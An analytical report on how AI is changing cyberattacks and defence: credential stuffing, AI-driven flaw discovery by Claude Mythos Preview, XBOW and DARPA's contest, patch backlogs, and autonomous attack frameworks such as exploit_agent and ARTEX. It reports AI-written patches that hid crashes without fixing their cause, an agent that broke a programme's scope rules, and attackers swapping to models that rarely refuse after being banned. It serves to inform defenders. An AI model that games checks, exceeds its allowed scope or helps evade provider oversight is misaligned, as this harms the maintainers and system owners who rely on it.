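Sorting the stolen data did not require AI either. The seller advertised lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry, and 23andMe's data already labelled people that way. A language model helps more when the stolen data is disorganized.

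The thousands of credentials harvested in the six-hour operation can't be compared directly with the 14,000 23andMe accounts that an attacker opened over five months in 2023, because a harvested credential may be a duplicate, expired or otherwise useless. The 23andMe attacker may also have worked slowly on purpose, since a sudden flood of failed logins attracts attention. That attack, which did not use AI, affected far more people than anyone has linked to the six-hour operation. The harm a stolen credential does depends heavily on what the service lets one account see.

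### How defences change the result

Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts at Microsoft and estimated that a second login factor cut the risk of compromise by 98.56% where credentials had leaked. At that rate, about 14 of the 1,000 accounts above would still be compromised. This number is rough because the study's accounts are unlike those of a shop or a DNA service, but a second factor could be much less effective and still make the attack unprofitable.

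A second factor protects only the people who use it. If half the customers turn it on, the attacker still opens about 507 accounts, 500 belonging to people without it and about seven to people with it. 23andMe had offered a second factor but required it only after the breach. The British data regulator fined the company £2.31 million in 2025 and counted the lack of a mandatory second factor among the company's failings.

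Rate limits restrict how many login attempts a site accepts in a given time. A limit on each account does little against credential stuffing, because the attacker may try only one password per account. A limit on each internet address works better, unless the attacker uses many addresses. At ten attempts an hour, testing a million username and password pairs would take more than 11 years from one address but only ten hours from 10,000 addresses. Watching the total number of failed logins across the site works better. If the site blocks the attack after 50,000 attempts, the attacker will have opened about 50 accounts.

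Passkeys replace the password with a pair of matching keys, a secret one on the customer's device and a public one held by the site. At each login the site sends a new random challenge, and the device signs it to prove that it has the secret key, without sending the key itself. The key works only on the real site's address, so a copied login page captures nothing an attacker can use. Leaked passwords are useless against a site that accepts only passkeys, but many sites keep passwords as a fallback, and attackers can still try leaked ones there.

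| Defence on the site | Accounts opened with a million pairs |
|---|---|
| Password only | 1,000 |
| Second factor, used by half the customers | about 507 |
| Second factor, used by everyone | about 14 |
| Attack blocked after 50,000 attempts | about 50 |
| Passkeys, with no password fallback | 0 |

Attackers usually get around a second factor by deceiving a person. Google Cloud reports that voice calls were used in 17% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated in the second half of 2025. In some of these calls, criminals posed as employees and persuaded help desks to reset logins. Google Cloud advises help desks to see the caller on video or get a manager's approval before resetting a login. Software flaws can also let attackers bypass a second factor. According to Mandiant, Google disclosed in May 2026 that a criminal had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit that bypassed the second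 factor in a popular administration tool.

These defences help much less against harvesting. Many of the credentials stored on company machines are keys and tokens that programs use to identify themselves to other programs, and a program can't confirm its identity with a code sent to a phone. A stolen key generally works until it expires or somebody cancels it. Companies therefore have to limit what each key can open, replace exposed keys quickly and watch for unusual use. The 2022 keys would have been useless to the attacker if their owner had replaced them in 2023.

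### What an agent could add to stuffing

Scripts could already submit username and password pairs, spread the attempts over many IP addresses, stay within a site's rate limits and record the successes. An AI agent can do little to raise the success rate, which depends mainly on how many people reused their passwords. It could plausibly help by working out an unfamiliar login page, repairing the attack when the site changes, and judging which of the opened accounts are valuable.

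The first two matter most for small targets. Trying one leaked password for each of Pellworth's 400 employees would open 0.4 accounts on average at the usual rate, so it would not be worth a criminal's time to spend an afternoon adapting a script to Pellworth's login page. If an agent can adapt the script for almost nothing, the same criminal could attack 1,000 companies of that size and expect to open about 400 accounts. The success rate would be the same, but the attacks would reach firms that were previously too small to be worth the trouble.

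There is very little public evidence that AI agents are carrying out credential stuffing. The six-hour operation collected credentials from vulnerable systems, and Recon checked secrets that had already been stolen. GTG-1002's agent tried stolen credentials inside networks it had entered, which is closer to stuffing but still a different attack. Mandiant has seen various attackers use agents for reconnaissance, credential harvesting and checking vulnerabilities, but does not list stuffing. No published case seems to report how many attempts an agent made in a stuffing campaign and how many succeeded, or to compare its results with a script's.

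That may be partly because credential stuffing with AI would look like any other credential stuffing. A failed login does not show whether a person, a script or an agent arranged it. But criminals may also have seen no reason to pay for a language model to do what a cheap script does well. An agent that reads each page afresh costs more per attempt, and when only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, that cost largely determines whether the attack is profitable. It probably makes more sense to have an agent write and repair the script, and to have the script make the million login attempts.

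### Did AI change how intruders enter cloud systems?

If agents were transforming break-ins, the change might appear in statistics on how intruders get in. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* ranked weak or absent credentials as the most common way into its customers' systems in the first half of 2025, at 47.1% of incidents. In the second half, their share fell to 27.2%, while the share for flaws in software that customers ran themselves rose from 2.9% to 44.5%.

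Google published percentages of incidents, and the samples behind them may be small. The smallest samples that would produce these percentages are 34 incidents in the first half of the year and 81 in the second. Larger samples could also produce them, so the last column below is only an illustration.

| Way in | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Incidents, if the samples were 34 and 81 |
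|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or absent credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% | 16, then 22 |
| Faulty configuration | 29.4% | 21% | 10, then 17 |
| Exposed interfaces | 11.8% | 4.9% | 4, then 4 |
| Software flaws | 2.9% | 44.5% | 1, then 36 |

On those numbers, break-ins through weak credentials became more common even though their share fell by almost half. The falling share is also little evidence about stuffing or harvesting, because weak passwords are those an attacker can guess, and a stolen password may be very strong.

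The 2.9% is also a little odd, because Google Cloud gives it as the first-half figure both for all software flaws and for just those that let an attacker run commands remotely. The figure for that type later rose to 13.6%. If both first-half figures are right, all other software flaws went from nothing to about 31% of incidents in six months. Attackers may have changed their methods that quickly, or Google may have changed how it classified the cases.

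Even if the shift is real, AI may not explain it. An AI effect should also show up in other ways, such as break-ins through previously unknown flaws, which used to take rare skill to find. But the intruders mostly used known flaws. Google Cloud names two, one of which, React2Shell, became public only in December 2025. A single serious flaw in popular software can dominate half a year's statistics within a few weeks, with or without AI.

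The speed of the attacks is more suggestive of AI, which could well have helped someone write the exploits faster. Criminals were installing cryptocurrency-mining programs on victims' machines about 48 hours after React2Shell became public, and Google says the typical delay before mass exploitation shrank from weeks to days. But attackers were using Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging program, within a day or so of its disclosure in December 2021, before any of them had a capable coding model.

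A general effect of AI should also appear outside Google's cloud, but Mandiant's investigations across major cloud and online software services in the same half-year found nearly the reverse of Google's pattern. Intruders got in through identity problems, such as stolen credentials and deceived staff, in 83% of cases, and through software flaws in 2%. These percentages depend heavily on whose incidents are counted. Google's customers include many small ones that fall to automated cryptocurrency miners, while Mandiant's clients tend to be organisations dealing with a serious theft.

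*M-Trends 2026* (Mandiant, 2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, reports that software flaws were the most common way attackers got in for the sixth year running. Software flaws took the lead years before attackers had AI agents, so their lead in 2025 is not evidence that attackers were using AI.

Google says better credential protection closed the easy routes and pushed attackers towards software flaws. The company has an obvious interest in this explanation, though the falling shares attributed to faulty configurations and exposed interfaces are consistent with it. In *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026), an informal post on Security Boulevard, a Google Cloud employee expects some readers to blame AI and replies that "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct".

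The 2025 figures therefore do not show an effect of AI, but they don't rule one out. A proper test would compare how quickly attackers exploited similar flaws before and after capable agents appeared, and record in which cases they used AI. Later data may be more informative. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published at the end of September, found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit software flaws.

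## Claude Mythos Preview and the automated search for software flaws

The intruders in Google Cloud's 2025 figures mostly used software flaws that were already public. AI systems found their first few previously unknown flaws in widely used software in 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious ones within weeks. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. By November, the people who maintain the affected software had fixed about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

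### Reading, guessing and testing

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran the search. An agent gets a program and its source code on an isolated machine with no internet connection. It reads the code, hypothesizes where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the hypothesis, repeating these steps as needed. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that demonstrates the flaw.

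Suppose Pellworth's ordering website lets shops upload a list of products. The agent reads the upload code and notices that it sets aside memory for 50 lines but doesn't seem to check how many lines the file has. It writes a 60-line file and uploads it to its own copy of the site. If the program crashes, the agent has confirmed the flaw. If an earlier check rejects the file, the agent drops the idea and keeps reading the code.

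Many copies of the agent can work at once. To keep them from all finding the same flaw, Anthropic had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, then gave each copy a different file, starting with the highest-rated. Another copy read the finished reports and threw out flaws that were real but would rarely matter.

Fuzzing, the older automatic method, runs a program on malformed inputs without reading its code. A fuzzer usually keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and varies those further. It would find the 60-line crash quickly, but it does much worse when a crash requires a combination that random changes rarely produce. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program that researchers have fuzzed heavily. The flaw appears only if a single video frame contains vastly more pieces than normal.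 A fuzzer was very unlikely to build such a frame by chance, but a careful reader of the code could notice that two parts of the program stored the same number in different sizes.

### Why confirmation matters more than volume

A language model can produce plausible reports of flaws all day, and somebody has to check them. The cost of that checking depends on how many of the reports are real:

human time per real flaw = time to check one report ÷ share of reports that are real

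If each report takes an hour to check and 5% of reports describe real flaws, a maintainer spends 20 hours checking, on average, for each real flaw. At 90%, that falls to about 1 hour and 7 minutes. Producing ten times as many reports at the 5% rate would find more flaws, but the maintainer would still spend 20 hours per real flaw and would have ten times as many reports to check.

During 2025, junk reports written with AI flooded the curl project's bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding flaws. Curl is a free program for transferring data that is built into many other products. According to LWN, lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people opened new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project ended the bounty at the start of February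 2026.

Automatic confirmation moves most of this work to the finder's computer. For memory errors, a checking tool can stop the program when it accesses memory it should not. Anthropic used such a tool when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, searched Firefox, and all 112 reports the company sent to the browser's developers turned out to describe real flaws. GitHub's *Raising the bar* likewise requires people who submit AI-assisted reports to the company's bounty programme to reproduce the flaw first and include a working demonstration.

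But a crash is an unusually clear signal. If Pellworth's website let one shop read another's invoices, nothing would crash, and a checker would need to know who was supposed to see what. A crash also shows only that the program failed. Someone must still judge how much an attacker could gain from it, and Anthropic and the maintainers have differed on this.

### From Big Sleep to the AI Cyber Challenge

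In October 2024, Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's Project Zero and DeepMind teams, found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that an attacker could probably have exploited. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) had given the agent recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related errors that the changes had left in place. This is easier than searching without a lead, since programmers often make the same mistake in several places.

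The team then tried to find the flaw by fuzzing but had not succeeded after 150 hours of processor time. They still thought a fuzzer built for a particular target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. Google's *A summer of security* (2025) reports a later find with more obvious practical value, an SQLite flaw that only attackers had known about. Google's threat analysts had supplied a lead in that case too.

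Big Sleep's team had chosen SQLite because a contestant in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had just found a less serious flaw there. The challenge, a successor to the agency's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, was a two-year contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, so they knew how many there were to find. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 of the planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024).

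A year later, seven finalists ran for about 143 hours and together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) says teams patched "68% of the vulnerabilities identified", but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and about 80% of those found. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 patches were for Java programs and none were for C. Successful tasks cost about $152 each on average.

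To see how much of this came from language models, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran plain fuzzing on the same 63 flaws. It caught 34 by itself, including three-quarters of those in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. The models helped most when a recent code change gave a clue about where to look, or when an input had to satisfy strict rules to reach the flaw.

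The ranking of the teams is less informative because several systems crashed or ran out of disk space partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied fairly basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

### What Anthropic said Mythos had found

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost roughly $500. The run that found the oldest flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

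Most of the findings were memory errors, partly because those are easy to verify. After the automatic checks, Anthropic sent the most serious reports to professional contractors. By the time of the announcement, the contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Based on these reviews, Anthropic estimated that it had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more in the next category down. The estimate assumed that the other reports were as good as these 198, which were unlikely to be typical because Anthropic had prioritized the most serious ones.

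Outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published digital fingerprints of some of its reports. Anyone can later use these to confirm that Anthropic had written the reports by April, but not that the flaws they describe are real or serious.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objects that readers must take the results on trust, and flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The post includes no test to support this denial, but other evidence makes it reasonable to doubt that Mythos is better.

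### A jump in exploits and an unclear gain in discovery

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

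Anthropic's own comparison supports this. It gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already patched, and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the ability to develop exploits concerned Anthropic most in its internal testing, more than the ability to find complex flaws.

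The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret. Epoch found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The security startup AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

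Mozilla's results seem to be the strongest evidence of a real gain. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview helped find in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But Anthropic does not say how much computing or staff time went into each search, so differences in effort could explain part of the gap here too.

The curl project got much less from the model. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reported that only one of the model's five findings was a vulnerability. Three were false, and one was a bug with no security consequences. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found flaws "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch inferred that those tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos could have found.

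Even if that is true, curl still had many flaws left to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that a community effort prompted by the Mythos result led to fixes for 18 flaws in a single release, a record for the project. In October, the project brought forward another release to fix 22 more, one of them significant, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Some of these may have been new, but one dated from 2001. Mythos had therefore missed flaws that other people found within weeks, in a program that several AI tools had already searched.

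Epoch thinks the model's advantage in discovery lies mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. A model that can write exploits can use them to test whether a suspected flaw is real, so the jump in exploit writing also helps with discovery. By the formula above, these advantages could help a maintainer a lot even if the number of flaws found stayed the same. Epoch's view fits poorly with the curl results, where most of the findings were wrong, but five findings are too few to give a reliable error rate.

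### XBOW's bounty record

A year before Mythos, the startup XBOW was using an AI agent to test live websites without access to their source code. In June 2025 it announced that the agent had reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. XBOW sells the agent, so the announcement also served as advertising.

Figures in XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* show that programme owners had so far accepted about 41% of the agent's nearly 1,060 reports as new and valid. They had resolved 130 and accepted another 303, mostly without going on to fix them. Of the rest, owners had marked 208 as duplicates and 209 as informative, 36 did not apply, and most of the others were waiting for a decision. *The Road to Top 1* also says that owners confirmed every report as a real security issue, but these figures do not support that.

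HackerOne's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* confirms XBOW's leaderboard position. However, the ranking measured reputation points, and *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* notes that XBOW never claimed to have earned the most money. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said that such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. XBOW averaged about 17 on an impact scale that runs to 50. Its founder, Oege de Moor, disputed that it found only simple flaws but acknowledged that its bounties did not cover its running costs. HackerOne has since ranked companies and individuals separately.

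Outside evidence therefore supports the fairly modest claim that in 2025 an agent could find large numbers of mostly low- and medium-severity flaws on real websites. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said the flaws such agents find are easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. XBOW built its system around that property, using separate checkers, many of them ordinary programs, to confirm what the agent reports. For one common type of website flaw, a checker opens the page in a browser to see whether the planted code runs.

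In *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, another XBOW account, Ziegler (2026) says this approach yields "zero false positives" and that there was no human in the loop. The previous summer, De Moor had put the false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. People also chose the targets and reviewed every report before submission, a review that HackerOne requires.

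XBOW mentions that one programme removed it for breaking a ban on automatic scanners. The company had used language models and some manual checking to turn each programme's written rules into instructions. An agent that works through thousands of sites can repeat a single misreading of the scope on many of them before anybody complains.

### What happens after a flaw is found

Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed normally follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainer privately and publishing the details later. The usual limit on the delay is 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix comes out if that is sooner. In the meantime, somebody has to reproduce the flaw, check whether it is already known, judge how serious it is and write a report. The maintainer then writes, tests and releases a fix, and every user has to install it.

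Anthropic publishes counts for most of these stages. The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from a copy of its dashboard preserved by the security mailing list Openwall (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
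| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the November column covers all Claude models and the May reviews covered only findings that the model had rated high or critical. They still show that patching lags behind reporting. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

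In May, Anthropic explained the unpatched flaws by saying that most reports were still inside the 90-day window, that it was probably missing some fixes, and that maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies because the window has passed for those reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later.

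The confirmation rate for reviewed findings, 94.2% in November, is also less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. The rate also excludes the 31,590 candidates that the outside firms had not reviewed. In April, Anthropic said that contractors were validating every report before it went out. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, or 63%, had gone directly to maintainers without that outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for raw findings. Anthropic warns on the dashboard that these unchecked reports may contain false positives.

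Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings in Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they may have reasons to play down its flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. The ledger also listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 fixes at the time, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts of fixes. In 18 cases, the maintainer had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

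Better bug reports have not reduced maintainers' work. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that curl no longer has a problem with junk reports, but that reports arrive at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the rate of earlier years. Maintainers can sometimes dismiss a careless report quickly, but they still need to answer a competent one properly, even if the flaw is minor. In November, curl joined a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, calls its findings trivial, and the project may reconsider taking part. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open when he wrote.

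Anthropic says serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly. The delay is worst in widely used software that volunteers maintain. Companies that own their code and pay people to maintain it can move much faster. Mozilla put its 271 fixes into one release, and businesses using a Claude product to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

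AI can write patches too, and the Cyber Challenge systems submitted theirs in 45 minutes on average. But a patch is harder to check than a flaw. Zhang and colleagues had experts read patches that had passed every automatic test, and found that 38 to 46% of those from two simpler coding agents were still wrong, as were about 16 to 21% of those from the more accurate contest systems. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, while others changed what the program did. One made an image program draw the wrong colours at the edges. A maintainer who accepts such patches unread may replace a known flaw with an unknown one, so faster patch-writing doesn't remove the need for a person who understands the code.

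### Does discovery help defenders or attackers?

Automated search may favour defenders because a developer can find and remove flaws in new code before releasing it, so attackers never get to use them. This happened with Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw. A single fix can also protect everyone who runs the program. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but are now a routine part of defence. They expect the same outcome for language models eventually, after a difficult transition. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, is more confident. Anthropic's product page *Defense at the pace threats now demand* quotes him as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla is unusually well placed to benefit, since it can fix its own browser and send the update to its users.

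Attackers have less to do than defenders, because they need only one flaw that works against their target and can skip the disclosure, the patch and the testing. They may also find the same flaws as defenders. About a fifth of XBOW's reports duplicated somebody else's, and maintainers had independently fixed some of Anthropic's findings before hearing about them. A quick patch may therefore remove a flaw that an attacker has found or would have found. But when thousands of confirmed flaws wait months for a patch, attackers can find some of them without seeing Anthropic's list.

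Fixes carry a risk of their own. Once a maintainer publishes one, anybody can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Turning that into a working exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did it without human help, in one difficult case in under a day and for less than $2,000. For each user of the software, the danger then lasts for a period that is easy to work out:

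days exposed = days until the user installs the fix − days until an exploit exists

Suppose Pellworth installs updates 30 days after they come out. If attackers need 14 days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for 16 days. If they need one day, it is exposed for 29 days and would have to install updates within 17 days to bring that back down to 16. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend updating automatically wherever possible and treating security fixes in third-party components as urgent.

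The evidence for a jump in ability is also strongest for exploit-writing, which favours attackers until fixes are installed. If models had improved only at discovery, defenders with early access could have worked through the backlog while attackers still struggled to exploit the flaws they found. How long the advantage lasts probably depends less on the next model than on whether volunteer projects get enough help with patches and how soon companies like Pellworth install them.

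## Attack systems that run without a person

On 16 November 2026, Google reported that an attacker had used an automated system, exploit_agent, that read newly published security fixes, inferred the flaws in the older software, wrote exploits for them and ran them.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described this as the first attack that AI ran from start to finish without a human. In the sentence Otto quotes, however, Google says only that attackers had used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which covers getting in. An intruder at Pellworth would still have to search the network, reach the backup server and copy the payroll records, and there is much less evidence that exploit_agent did that kind of work unattended.

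### From a published fix to a break-in

Google's analysts found exploit_agent on a staging server (a machine where an attacker keeps tools and stolen data) that the operator had left open to the internet. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that the system used several language models, some from AI companies and some running locally. It continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each fix. When it found a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and launched it automatically.

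Suppose Pellworth's ordering website runs on popular online shop software, and the software's maker publishes a fix at noon on Tuesday. The fix adds a check on who may download an invoice, so anyone who compares the two versions can see that the old one lacked it. A system like exploit_agent could work out how to exploit the missing check and try the attack on shops that have not updated. Pellworth installs updates only once a month, so its site would probably still be running the old version and could be under attack by that evening.

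Google thinks attackers may find studying fixes more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because there is a limited amount of material to study. If a fix changes 40 lines of a 500,000-line program, the system can start with those lines, where something is already known to have been wrong. Mythos Preview had to search whole programs that might have contained no flaws.

### The evidence for full autonomy

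The server held the attack system and data stolen from victims. A comment in a configuration file labelled the language model keys as being for "auto-exploitation". Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), called it the first example "that we identified" of an attacker using language models to automate finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations. Google therefore claims that the attacker used the system for real break-ins. In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said only that the attacker had prepared the system to attempt break-ins without a person steering each step.

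The files show what the system was built to do, and the stolen data shows that the operator broke into somebody's systems. Proving that the system did this on its own would require logs that tie a particular victim to a run in which nobody intervened. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the data could have come from break-ins that didn't involve exploit_agent. The press accounts don't give the number of victims or attempts, or a success rate. The comment about the keys also calls the project a "pilot", so the operator may still have been trying it out.

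The evidence is weaker still for what happened after a break-in. Investigators found scripts for exploring a victim's network and for installing web shells, small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. One script removed rival attackers' web shells. A person can start such scripts by hand, and it is unclear from the press accounts whether the agents decided when to run them.

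People also built the system, obtained access to the models and presumably decided which applications to watch. Even so, exploit_agent seems more autonomous than the systems in the earlier cases. GTG-1002's operators approved each break-in, and in the six-hour credential operation the attacker had a foothold before the agents started work. The operator of exploit_agent apparently gave permission once, in advance, for break-ins at sites they might never have looked at.

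Google did not name a group or a state. Comments in Russian suggest that a Russian speaker wrote or ran the system, but they are weak evidence of where that person lives or works, and criminals often reuse each other's code. Data on the server suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The operator may have chosen France deliberately, or those sites may simply have used software that the system could attack.

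### The steps before it

In May 2026, Google disclosed the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login factor in an administration tool, and a criminal had planned to use it on many targets at once. Google said that discovering it beforehand "may have prevented its use". Both the role of AI and the averted attack are Google's judgements, since an exploit contains no record of who wrote it. If Google is right, AI helped with the work that used to require the rarest skill, but a person would still have decided when and where to attack.

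As late as September, Google said it had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published at the end of October, describes the more advanced attackers as only beginning to move from simple prompts to agents at that point. The report on exploit_agent came two weeks later. The change may have been less sudden than these dates suggest, because they reflect when Google found the evidence. The operator of exploit_agent left a server exposed, and a more careful attacker could have had a similar system earlier without anybody noticing.

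### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build the software that connected Claude to its tools. By the autumn of 2026, attackers had several free alternatives. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) lists five that attackers have used: ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. All five are open-source frameworks for penetration testing with agents. They can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics in response to the target.

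Criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups have experimented with such frameworks. One attacker used CAIRN in an intrusion at an American aerospace organisation, and another used a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia between late August and early October. A Chinese group was building its own framework, probably for spying.

ARTEX has attracted the most attention. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the user describes a goal in ordinary language, and agents turn it into commands and run them. The developer released it in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Criminals used it to attack South Korean financial institutions and steal personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

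The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. Its alert does not compare these people with similar people using the older free tools, so it does not show whether ARTEX makes them more capable than those tools would. The claim about several targets is easier to believe, since running many copies of a program takes no extra skill.

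The developer said ARTEX was for authorised testing within a defined scope and withdrew the code on 8 October, after reports of abuse. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, adds that the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool. But a downloaded program cannot easily check whether a system's owner has agreed to the scope of a test.

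Withdrawing the code did not stop ARTEX from spreading, because other people had copies and a commercial version was on sale. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a cumulative total of 8,427 panels by 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, whom the publicity had probably attracted too, so the total is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

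ARTEX also weakens model providers' oversight. It has no model of its own and works with many, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and several Chinese ones. The FBI says attackers mostly chose Chinese models, in particular cheap DeepSeek models that rarely refused requests. If Anthropic or OpenAI bans an attacker's account, the attacker can connect ARTEX to another company's model. No provider can monitor the local models that exploit_agent could use.

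### Noisy attacks and slow responses

Google says these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". A careful human intruder may wait days between steps to avoid attention. An agent that makes hundreds of attempts in a few minutes leaves many failed requests in the target's logs, and traces in the code it writes. The FBI's notice of 5 December 2026, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks*, uses the Trump administration's required term for AI. It lists signs of an agent at work, including rapid changes to requests that have just failed and the use of credentials the agent has just found.

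These signs should make agents easier to detect, but a three-hour intrusion at night would still be over before Pellworth's administrator read the alarms. Security software that blocks suspicious activity automatically would be more effective, and the FBI records that such software stopped some attempts at lateral movement. Google expects the frameworks to produce fewer of these signs as they and the models improve.

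### The race after a fix

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released fixes for two flaws. Within days, hundreds of purported exploits circulated. Most did not work, and Otto reports that AI had probably written them. Google complained of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't".

Non-working exploits are a nuisance mainly for defenders. If 300 are circulating, 3 of them work, and a security analyst needs 20 minutes to test each, testing them all would take 100 hours. An attacker with an automated system can try them all on a practice copy of the software, or on real targets, and keep the ones that work. Pellworth does not need to know which exploits work if it can install the fix at once. But large organisations often use reports of working exploits to decide which updates to install first, and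 hundreds of false reports make those reports less useful as a guide.

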